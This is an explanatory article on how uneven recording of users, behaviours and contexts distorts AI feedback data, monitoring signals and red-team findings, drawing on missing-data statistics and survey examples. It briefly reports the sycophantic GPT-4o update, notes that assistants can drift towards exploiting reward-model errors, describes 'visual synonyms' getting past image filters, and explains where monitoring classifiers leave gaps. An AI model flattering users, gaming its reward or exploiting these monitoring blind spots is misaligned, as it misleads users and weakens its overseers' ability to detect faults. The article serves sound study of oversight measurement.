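# How unequal observability of subgroups distorts AI oversight signals and feedback training

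## The three kinds of record and what leaves no trace in them

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic could read everything that their AI assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, write. Developers instead rely on records, meaning any traces of interactions that they can use. Three kinds matter most: human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers; monitoring logs, which hold stored conversations and the results of automated checks on them; and red-teaming findings, which come from testers who try to make a model misbehave. Developers use these records both to measure how well a model behaves and to train it further. When some users, behaviours or contexts of use leave records far more often than others, figures calculated from the records can misdescribe the model, and training on the records can change its behaviour in ways nobody chose, even if every record is accurate.

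Suppose a tenant in England asks an assistant how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The assistant gives a clear, polite answer based on another country's rule. The tenant believes it, types "thanks, that helps" and closes the window. The developer's chance of learning about this failure depends heavily on who the tenant is.

The tenant may have been a paid rater playing a part. Raters often work through a data vendor, under a long document of instructions. The rater sees two answers to the same question and marks a preference, perhaps on an eight-point scale. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, developers commonly reduce that rating to which answer won before training. The dataset typically holds the prompt, both answers, the choice and often a timestamp. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater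 State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that it usually lacks the rater's workload, time on task and earlier reading. This is still the fullest trace the conversation could leave, but it reveals the error only if the rater happens to know English rent law.

A consumer who clicks thumbs-up also leaves a trace. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user clicks either thumb, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. In this case, the stored feedback would be a positive rating for a wrong answer.

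If the same consumer doesn't click, what happens to the chat depends on a privacy setting. If the consumer has allowed training, Anthropic may keep the chat in de-identified form for up to five years. Otherwise the chat stays out of ordinary training, and if the user deletes it, it leaves the company's back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* makes an exception for conversations that automated safety systems flag as violations of its usage policy, which the company keeps for up to two years, with the safety scores kept for up to seven. A mistake about rent doesn't violate that policy, so the exception doesn't apply, and at best the developer has a transcript with no judgement attached.

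Finally, the tenant may have been talking to a letting agency's help desk, which runs on a model the agency rents from OpenAI. By default, OpenAI keeps business customers' prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and does not train on them. Under a zero data retention contract, it keeps neither after processing the request. Automated checks still run, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the narrow signal about suspected misuse they can produce. A polite answer about rent would not trigger one, so under such a contract the developer would be left with neither the conversation nor a signal about it.

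### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers that people wrote, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. These demonstrations are expensive, and qualities like tone or tact have no single right answer to imitate. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, so raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

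The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B,

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater picks A. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting runs the formula backwards: the developers have the choices and search for the scores that make those choices most probable. In practice they maximise the average of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over all the comparisons they have recorded.

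The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every possible answer to the rent question would not change the predicted choices. A comparison therefore shows which answer was better but not whether either was good. As Lambert notes, every answer on offer may be wrong. If both candidates had given the tenant foreign law, the rater's choice would have trained the reward model on a difference in tone.

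The average covers only recorded comparisons, so a type of question that supplies a tenth of them gets a tenth of the weight, whatever its share of real use. If a type supplies none, it gets no weight, but the reward model still scores answers to it by extrapolating from other material.

In the reinforcement learning stage, developers maximise the average score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(current assistant, reference model)

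KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The number τ sets how heavily training penalizes that distance. Training includes this penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and an assistant trained hard to score well may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but learn from the same kind of recorded pairs.

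Ratings of single answers can enter training too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward signal. Applications also show ordinary users two answers side by side and ask them to choose. Companies train on the choices from some applications and use those from others only to compare models. Outsiders can check little of this. Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

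### How logs and red-team findings feed back

Monitoring starts from live traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, built from versions of Claude, that each detect one type of policy violation during a conversation. After a detection, the company may add instructions that steer the answer, stop the answer, or warn or close the account. Staff review supplements the automated monitoring. Some misuse only becomes visible in bulk, so Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries account by account. When these checks turn up harmful outputs, the safeguards staff can work with the training teams on changes to the reward models. Flag counts can also serve as an oversight signal, a number that people rely on to judge whether a model behaves well. Classifiers add to that number only for types of violation that somebody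 has thought of and built a classifier to detect.

Red-teaming depends even more on what somebody thought of. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how a campaign runs. Staff decide which risks to test, recruit testers to match, choose which version of the model they will get, give them an interface and instructions, and turn the results into evaluations. A typical finding consists of a prompt and the model's output (or a whole conversation), a category, a risk level and the tester's reasons for choosing that level. Testers of the DALL-E image generators, for example, found that "visual synonyms" got past the filters against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. Outside experts in fields such as terrorism and child safety run comparable stress tests for Anthropic, which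 uses the findings to shape its policies, training and detection systems.

The choice of which risks to test determines much of what testers will find. OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3. External testers can add to the list, but Ahmad and colleagues say that internal teams generally make the first decisions. Because testers stage these interactions themselves, the number of findings is a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter a fault.

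### Observation rates

The target population is all the interactions someone wants to draw a conclusion about, whether or not they were recorded. If the claim is that an assistant answers legal questions correctly 95% of the time, the target population is every legal question anyone asks it, including those that arrive through the letting agency. A subgroup is a set of interactions that share a kind of user, a model behaviour or a context of use. The observation rate of a subgroup, which statisticians call the propensity, is the probability that an interaction in it leaves a usable record.

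Users may rate very few of an AI assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. The researchers then had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message, which gave a signal for about 8% of turns. That signal was overwhelmingly negative.

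That is a big improvement, but it still leaves gaps. A conversation with a single message has no follow-up to classify, which removes a third of all conversations. Nam and colleagues also sampled only people who had made more than ten requests, a cut-off based on median use, so the lightest users were never observed. The researchers warn that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong, and "thanks, that helps" would probably count as a success for the rent answer.

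What distorts a picture is less a low rate than an unequal one. In expectation,

share of the records = share of the population × (subgroup's observation rate ÷ average observation rate)

so a subgroup's share of the records can grow while its share of real use stays put. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran into this with more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations. They were looking for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that the proportion rose over the year to late 2025. Perhaps such conversations really had become more common. But as models improve, users have fewer plain failures to complain about, and the troubling conversations would then fill more of the feedback without any increase in number. The ratings alone could not settle which it was.

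Observation rates can differ across users. OpenAI (2026) states that its public usage statistics, called Signals, leave out people who declare an age under 18 and people who have opted out of having their data used for training, so both groups have an observation rate of zero in those statistics.

Records can differ across a model's behaviours. Before the April 2025 update, most of OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch dealt with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against their interest. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

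They can also differ across contexts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on accounts that individuals manage themselves and excludes enterprise use and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical work.

### Small, dissenting and under-recorded groups

When a model serves a group badly, collecting more data on that group helps only sometimes, depending on the cause of the problem. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women, and the detector gets better at detecting their smiles. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that rates female job candidates too low, but it doesn't work because his labels are people's opinions of the candidates, and adding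 more of the same opinions can't correct them.

A group may have few ratings simply because it is small. If 5% of a million conversations come from one group, and every conversation has a 2% chance of leaving a rating, the group supplies an expected 1,000 of 20,000 ratings, exactly its share. Suresh and Guttag, who use the same 5% figure, note that a model is still likely to be less robust for such a group because it has few examples to learn from.

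The group may instead disagree with the majority. Suppose people outside it prefer the shorter of two answers 70% of the time and people inside it only 20%. The pooled figure is 67.5%, and a reward model with no information about who is asking will score short answers higher for everyone. Recording everyone's preferences at the same rate would not change this result. Suresh and Guttag use the term "aggregation bias" for the error of fitting one model to populations that differ.

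A group can also be under-recorded, meaning that its share of the record is smaller than its actual share. If a group has 5% of a million conversations and its members rate 0.5% of them, while everyone else rates 2%, the group supplies 250 of 19,250 ratings, or 1.3%. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, under-records China and India. They hold more than a third of the world's people but supply 1% and 2.1% of the pictures, while the United States supplies about 45%. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories of picture from countries such as India and Pakistan.

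Under-recording also aggravates the other two problems. With a quarter as many ratings, the margin of error on any estimate for the small group doubles. The group's dissent nearly disappears from the pooled result, as the preference for short answers rises from 67.5% to 69.4%, within a point of what the majority would have produced alone. Worse, a developer who has only the ratings sees that the group makes up 1.3% of them and may well conclude that the group is tiny. To distinguish a tiny group from an under-recorded one, the developer needs a count of all conversations, including unrated ones.

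These sums assume that the 250 people who left a rating resemble the rest of their group. That assumption may not hold, because users tend to rate an answer when it delighted them or, far more often, when something broke (*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, 2026). The tenant who got the wrong rent rule was mildly satisfied and about to switch to another window, so they had no particular reason to rate the answer.

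## How selective recording biases an estimate

When the people who rate chatbot responses differ from those who don't, a developer needs to know how far off the ratings are and whether the error can be detected from the ratings alone. Statisticians studied both problems long before chatbots collected ratings, largely because so many people don't respond to surveys.

### Rubin's three cases

Let R equal 1 when an interaction leaves a usable record and 0 when it doesn't. Let Y be the outcome, say 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. Let X be what the developer knows about every interaction, recorded or not, such as the app, language or account type. The statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what R depends on.

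Suppose an app asks a random one in fifty users for a rating, and all of them oblige. R then depends on nothing at all, and statisticians call the unrated conversations *missing completely at random*:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

The plain average of the ratings is a fair estimate.

Now suppose the app asks one in fifty phone users but only one in five hundred laptop users. Phone users will crowd the ratings, but the phone ratings are still a fair sample of phone conversations, and the laptop ratings of laptop conversations. The term for this is *missing at random*:

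P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" misleads many people, because the condition allows observation rates to differ enormously between subgroups, as long as the rates don't depend on the outcome once X is known.

In most apps, though, users decide whether to rate. If annoyed phone users rate more often than contented ones, R depends on Y even after the developer controls for X, and the data are *missing not at random*.

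In *Missing at Random*, Rubin (1973) observed that most articles on missing values assumed the middle case and then ignored the process that removed the values. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore that process. For ordinary sampling calculations, the missing data must be "missing at random" and the observed data "observed at random". Later writers merged these two conditions into "missing completely at random".

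### The bias identity

Multiplying Y by R sets every unrecorded outcome to zero, so the average among recorded cases is E[YR] / P(R = 1). Subtracting the true average, E[Y], gives

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = ( E[YR] − E[Y] · P(R = 1) ) / P(R = 1) = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1)

The last step follows from the definition of covariance, since the average of R is P(R = 1), and requires no assumption about users. If recording is unrelated to the outcome, the covariance is zero and the ratings are right on average, however few there are. If good outcomes are recorded more often than bad ones, the covariance is positive and the ratings overstate satisfaction.

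The denominator deserves as much attention. For a yes-or-no outcome with true average p, the identity becomes

bias = p(1 − p) × (rate among the satisfied − rate among the dissatisfied) ÷ average rate

so what counts is the gap in observation rates relative to the average rate. Take an average rate of 0.6%, as among Google's programmers. Suppose half of all turns satisfy the user, and satisfied users rate 0.65% of the time while dissatisfied users rate 0.55% of the time. Nobody would notice a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, but it lifts recorded satisfaction from 50% to 54%.

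### Two groups of users

An assistant has a million conversations, 90% with users in group A and 10% with users in group B. Users are satisfied in 80% of group A's conversations and 50% of group B's, so the true overall satisfaction rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%.

Group A's users rate 4% of their conversations and group B's users rate 0.5%, regardless of the outcome. That yields 36,000 ratings from A, of which 28,800 are positive, and 500 from B, of which 250 are positive. The raw average is 29,050 out of 36,500, or 79.6%, and group B barely affects it because it supplies only 1.4% of the ratings.

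A developer who knows how many conversations each group had can correct this bias by weighting each group's result by its share of all conversations: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. Equivalently, the developer can weight each rating by one divided by its group's observation rate, so each A rating counts for 25 conversations and each B rating for 200.

No user in this example decided whether to rate based on how the conversation went. Satisfied users still rated 3.8% of the time and dissatisfied users 3.2%, because group A is both more satisfied and more willing to rate. The ratings are missing not at random if the developer can't tell group A from group B, but missing at random if the developer can. The classification therefore depends on both the records and what the developer knows, so it can't be determined until someone specifies what X contains.

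If satisfied B users instead rate 0.9% of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.1%, group B's overall rating rate is still 0.5% and it still supplies 500 ratings, but 450 of them are positive.

| | Truth | Ratings when B's users rate regardless of outcome | Ratings when satisfied B users rate more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A satisfied | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Group B satisfied | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Raw average | 77% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
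| Average reweighted by group | 77% | 77% | 81% |

Reweighting has made the estimate worse. Group B's figure is 40 points too high, but B supplies only 1.4% of the ratings, so this error adds only about half a point to the raw average. Reweighting raises B's share to 10%, so the same error adds four points. Reweighting also removes the 2.6 points of error caused by the shortage of B ratings, but this doesn't fully offset the increase.

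The developer would also conclude that B is happier than A, and might reasonably focus on A for the next month.

Reweighting can still help under this kind of selection. It pulls the average towards B's recorded figure, so in this example it helps as long as that figure stays below A's 80%, which means that satisfied B users rate less than four times as often as dissatisfied ones. In the table they rate nine times as often. If dissatisfied B users rated more often instead, reweighting would push the estimate below the true average, and it would do more harm than good once they rated about 2.7 times as often as satisfied ones. A developer would need these ratios to decide whether to reweight, and the ratings don't contain them.

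### One set of ratings, many explanations

The 450 positive and 50 negative ratings from group B's 100,000 conversations are consistent with very different shares of those conversations having gone well. The share could be 90% if satisfied and dissatisfied users both rated 0.5% of their conversations. It could be 50% if satisfied users rated 0.9% and dissatisfied users rated 0.1%, or only 10% if satisfied users rated 4.5% and dissatisfied users rated about 0.056%.

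More ratings would not help the developer choose among the three explanations. If B's traffic grew a hundredfold, the developer would have 45,000 positive and 5,000 negative ratings, and all three would still fit perfectly. Looking for odd patterns in the ratings would not help either, because the explanations differ only in the opinions of users who left no rating.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) states the problem in general form for customer ratings. The records show how often each score both occurs and gets recorded, α(y) = P(Y = y, R = 1). The true frequency of a score is α(y) / π(y), where π(y) is the observation rate among customers who would give that score. The only restriction the records place on the rates π(y) is that the resulting frequencies must add up to one. Many sets of rates satisfy this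 restriction, and each implies its own average rating.

What can a developer conclude without assuming anything about why people rate? Chen and colleagues rederive an answer from the economist Charles Manski, which is to fill in the missing outcomes with the worst possible values and then with the best. For a yes-or-no outcome,

lowest possible average = P(R = 1) × recorded average

highest possible average = P(R = 1) × recorded average + P(R = 0)

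When satisfied B users rate more, 0.5% of B's users leave ratings, and the recorded average is 90%. B's true satisfaction could be as low as 0.5% × 90% = 0.45% if every silent user was dissatisfied, or as high as 0.45% + 99.5% = 99.95% if every one was satisfied. This interval is as wide as the unrecorded share, so it shrinks only when a larger fraction of B's users leave ratings. It is also sharp, meaning that every value inside it is compatible with the records, so no valid method could narrow it without further information or assumptions.

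An interval from 0.45% to 99.95% is nearly as wide as it would be with no ratings, and it describes the evidence accurately. A dashboard might show a narrow confidence interval around 90%, but that narrowness comes entirely from an assumption about silent users that usually nobody has written down.

If the developer trusts group A's ratings, the average for the whole assistant can be estimated much more precisely. With A fixed at 80%, the overall figure must lie between 72.0% and 82.0%, because B makes up only a tenth of the conversations. So a developer can have a decent estimate of average satisfaction while knowing almost nothing about satisfaction in group B's 100,000 conversations, and reporting only the average will conceal that gap.

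Wide bounds can still settle some decisions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that help decide who gets bail or credit, where outcomes are visible only for people who were released or received the loan. They look for cases where an algorithm in use falls short of the best achievable combination of accuracy and fairness under every possible set of missing outcomes. For certain standard measures, they can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Where the bounds don't settle a decision, it requires either an assumption about selection or more information from people whose outcomes were not recorded.

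### Overlap

To recover the true average, the data must be missing at random and also satisfy overlap, which means every kind of case has some chance of being recorded. Liu, Molinari and Velez use a strict form of overlap, in which the observation rate never falls below some fixed level above zero.

In the example, reweighting multiplied each B rating by 200, or 1 ÷ 0.005. If B's observation rate were zero, perhaps because all its users were business customers with zero data retention contracts, there would be no ratings to multiply. The lack of ratings might be unrelated to how B's conversations went, since the contracts were signed beforehand, but the developer would still know nothing about B's satisfaction. The overall average could again be anything from 72% to 82%.

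A developer can still produce an estimate by assuming that B resembles A, which gives 80%. This may be a sensible guess for some purposes, but it depends on that assumption and uses no data on what B's users did.

Observation rates slightly above zero cause a milder version of the same problem. At a rate of 0.005%, group B would leave about five ratings, each standing for 20,000 conversations, and one user's bad mood would move B's estimate by 20 points. This type of weighting is also extremely sensitive to errors in small estimated rates, because it divides by them, as Meng (2018) warns in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

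Unlike the missing-at-random assumption, the overlap assumption can be partly checked by a developer. Counting conversations and ratings by language, app and account type shows which of these subgroups have no ratings. But the counts cover only traits the developer logs, so a category with many ratings can still contain a subgroup with none.

### Why a bigger sample can mislead more

Meng's paper began with a question from a statistical agency: should it trust a 5% survey sample or an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population? Its answer starts from the bias identity. Replace the covariance with a correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. R is either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of the population on record. Dividing by f gives

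error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and whether it is recorded, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The formula gives the exact error for a particular dataset, as long as the recorded values are correct.

The number of records enters the formula only through f. A million ratings are a lot out of 1.1 million conversations but very few out of a billion.

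Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N for a population of N, which cancels the effect of population size. Nothing keeps ρ this small in self-selected data. If ρ settles at some fixed value because of how people behave, the error stays the same as the population grows, while the error of a random sample of the same size would shrink. The ratio of the first error to the second grows with √N, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

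In the 36,500 ratings from groups A and B, ρ is only 0.012 when B's users rate regardless of outcome, a correlation most researchers would dismiss. The usual margin-of-error formula treats the ratings as a random sample and gives 79.6% plus or minus 0.4 points, but the true value is 77%, about twelve standard errors away. If traffic grows tenfold and rating habits stay the same, the margin shrinks to about 0.13 points around the same wrong number. Meng summarizes this effect as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves", and it is known as the big data paradox.

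Collecting more data this way does not increase the error. It removes the uncertainty that would have made somebody cautious.

A convenient way to express the damage is the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same typical error. It is roughly

f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

The estimate from the raw ratings is about as accurate as one from 264 random ratings. A developer who picked 1,000 conversations at random would therefore get a better estimate than 36,500 volunteers gave, if the developer could learn how satisfied each user was. When satisfied B users rate more often, the raw ratings are only as accurate as about 180 random ones, and reweighting lowers that to about 110.

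Meng illustrates this with the 2016 US presidential election. He guesses, very roughly, that polls in the final weeks together captured the opinions of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If Trump's supporters were a tenth of a percentage point less likely than other voters to report their preference, the effective sample size would be about 400, and the margin of error would be about 5 points instead of 0.06. The assumed gap roughly matches a correlation of −0.005 that Meng estimated from a large election survey once the results were known.

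Very high coverage does help. With ρ at 0.05, records on half the population are worth at most 400 random cases, records on 80% about 1,600, and records on 99% about 39,600. For the agency's kind of question, Meng compares a dataset covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey to which 60% of people respond. The larger dataset gives a more accurate estimate unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the limit falls to about 13 times. Thumbs-up data that cover well under 1% of turns are far below these coverage levels.

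All of these calculations need the true average, because ρ cannot be estimated from the records alone. If it could, anyone could calculate the error and subtract it. Researchers therefore learn about ρ in the unusual cases where the true average becomes known later, as it does after an election.

### The vaccine surveys

Survey estimates of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States could also be checked against the true figure. In early 2021 several surveys asked adults whether they had received a first dose, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of those surveys with the CDC's counts.

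| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey came closest to the CDC figure, and its 95% intervals contained that figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart, yet its effective sample size in April was below 10. The CDC's counts also contain errors, but even allowing for 5% imprecision, Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 14 to 20 points too high.

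The bias came from how the large surveys recruited people, not from their size. Cheap recruitment methods made large samples possible but skewed who answered. Facebook showed invitations to its active users, and on a typical day between 0.5% and 1.5% of those invited took part. The Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 80% of households for which it had a mobile number or an email address, and fewer than 8% of those it sampled responded. Each survey therefore gave some adults no chance of appearing, which is a failure of overlap. By contrast, Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither.

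Reweighting did not fix the big surveys' estimates. Delphi–Facebook did not weight by education or race, so people without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated, remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. That accounts for some of its error. But the Census Bureau did weight by both, and its survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Unless respondents misreported their vaccinations on a large scale, vaccinated people must have been more likely to end up in the sample than unvaccinated people in the same weighting categories.

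Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, examined whether selection of that kind could produce errors as large as those observed. The method predicts vaccination from age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and measures how far respondents differ from the whole population on that prediction. A number φ between 0 and 1 represents how much responding depends on vaccination itself, and at φ = 0 the data are missing at random. The survey responses contain no information about φ, so Andridge varied it from 0 to 1 and reported the resulting interval.

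Those intervals contained the CDC figure in every wave of both surveys, whereas the published estimates did so only in the first two waves of the Census survey. The middle value, φ = 0.5, came very close to the CDC figure for Delphi–Facebook but overcorrected the earlier Census waves. Other statisticians had recommended 0.5 as a default before this study, so its success is more convincing than if Andridge had picked it after seeing the CDC figure, though the comparison covers only one outcome in one country.

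The result fits the idea that people who distrusted vaccines avoided a survey about the pandemic, but it doesn't prove it. Political partisanship predicts both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys. Neither big survey weighted by it, while Axios–Ipsos did in 6 of the 11 waves. If partisanship explains the remaining error, the data would have been missing at random for an analyst who knew everybody's party. The distinction matters in practice because an organisation can try to collect a missing trait.

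*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar error in India, where the Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. A survey a ninth of its size overestimated it by 14 points. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys, of which 29 missed the official rate by a statistically significant margin. Five of those 29 were too low, so an analyst can't assume the direction of the error.

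Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, objected to part of this criticism in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an early version of the comparison. They accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination but argued that they had built it to follow trends and compare places, and that a constant bias would not harm those uses. They calculated that it ranked the states by vaccination rate on 27 March as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have. By the summer, it did as well as a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000.

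They are right that effective sample size depends on the question. A dataset can be as informative as a random sample of ten people for one purpose and of thousands for another, and Meng also says that data quality depends on the purpose of the analysis. But their defence requires the bias to stay constant, and for national vaccination rates it did not. Bradley and colleagues found that the errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 by mid-May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

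An update to a model can change its ratings without changing how satisfied users are, because it can change who gives feedback. Yet AI developers rely on the same defence whenever they compare two versions by their ratings, that each version's figure may be wrong but the difference should be about right. Suppose an update leaves everyone exactly as satisfied as before but makes the assistant's failures more polite, so that dissatisfied B users complain less and satisfied ones click a little more. Group B moves from one column of the earlier table to the next, and its recorded satisfaction rises from 50% to 90%.

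## Who gives the feedback: paid raters and volunteering users

A change in who clicks is only one way for a feedback dataset to drift away from the conversations it should describe. Before a judgement reaches a reward model, somebody has to be in a position to give it, the right kind of question has to come up, the person has to respond through whatever button or form the interface offers, and the judgement has to survive the developer's cleaning. The observation rate is the product of these chances:

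observation rate = P(person is reachable) × P(question comes up) × P(person responds) × P(judgement is kept)

The chance of getting through each stage applies only to cases that got through the one before, so modest gaps compound. If members of one group are a third less likely than everyone else to get through each of the four stages, they are observed at about a fifth of everyone else's rate.

### Paid raters and the questions they answer

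Paid raters judge every comparison in a batch they accept, whereas users choose whether to leave feedback. A rater playing the tenant from the rent example would therefore judge even a dull answer. But a vendor still chooses the raters, and a developer still chooses what they see.

The users those raters stand in for keep changing. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The earliest users were disproportionately men, but the gender gap has narrowed dramatically, and use has grown faster in lower-income countries. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. A pool of raters that matched ChatGPT's first users would match its 2025 users much less closely, even if nobody had left the pool.

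To check how well raters match users, an analyst needs to know who the raters are. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to provide that information. People from many countries described themselves in a survey and then scored chatbots' answers in live conversations, so an analyst can link each score to the rater's survey answers.

Meta has trained on judgements from both raters and users, which allows a rough comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models, one trained on expert annotators' comparisons to score helpfulness and the other trained to predict which messages would get a heart, a reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on messages they love. The two scores tended to rise together. But when the engineers trained an assistant with a small weight on hearts,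 its helpfulness score fell by 4%, and with three times that weight it fell by 16%. Some of that loss probably comes from training for more goals at once. The rest suggests that annotators and users who leave hearts want somewhat different things, although those users may not be typical either.

Raters and users may also understand the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A rater who sticks to one reading will look reliable. If the guidelines impose that reading on all raters, they will also agree with each other, but users may still mean something else.

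The choice of questions also filters the data. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared prompt lengths in several preference datasets. The average prompt was 186 tokens (words or parts of words) in a 2022 Anthropic dataset and 168 in OpenAssistant, whose annotators wrote both sides of each conversation. It was 929 in the paper's own dataset, which was built from real ChatGPT conversations.

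The annotators' choice of questions doesn't explain all of that difference. Shi and colleagues selected conversations in which a user had reacted to an answer, and they counted everything before that answer as part of the prompt. Nam and colleagues found that Google programmers' conversations averaged about ten turns when the tone was negative and about four when it was neutral, so a search for complaints will also turn up long conversations. Still, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that real conversations were more diverse than the prompts in two annotated datasets.

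### Cleaning as a second selection

Once the ratings are in, developers discard some of them. Dropping unreliable raters sounds like simple quality control, but it can change the verdict.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people score equivalent requests consistently, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Some pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of the cases where one person scored both requests in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

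The inconsistent raters were also more lenient. Raters who contradicted themselves less than the median gave harm scores 13 points higher, on average, than the others. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

In the bias identity, R now marks whether a rating survives cleaning, and it correlates with Y, the harm score. A developer could easily miss this because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The remaining raters would probably resemble the original group on those traits.

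The verdict from the cleaned data may well be better, since someone who scores a request for reactor sabotage at 0 has probably misread it. But the scale could produce part of the pattern. Raters who give almost everything 95 or more have little room to contradict themselves, so they will look consistent as well as strict. Cleaning would then favour blunt raters over discerning ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model. A developer would need some standard of harm other than the ratings to find out which verdict is closer to the truth.

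Some ratings may not reflect any opinion. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. Because they looked only at cases where the scores clashed, this proportion doesn't show how common such ratings are in PRISM as a whole. Removing the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed so many verdicts because their ratings didn't scatter evenly around the right value. If they had, averaging a large number of ratings would have largely cancelled the errors.

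### Who clicks, and what the button can record

Most users never rate anything. The few ratings that Google's programmers left came from about 120 conversations, each with one programmer, so at least two-thirds of the 372 programmers left none.

Feedback rates are similarly low for other tools. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) finds that users of Asta, a set of AI tools for researchers, rate fewer than 2% of its reports. Users give a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. These rates may not carry over to other chatbots, which people may use for different tasks. Chatterji and colleagues, for instance, find that programming is a relatively small share of ChatGPT use.

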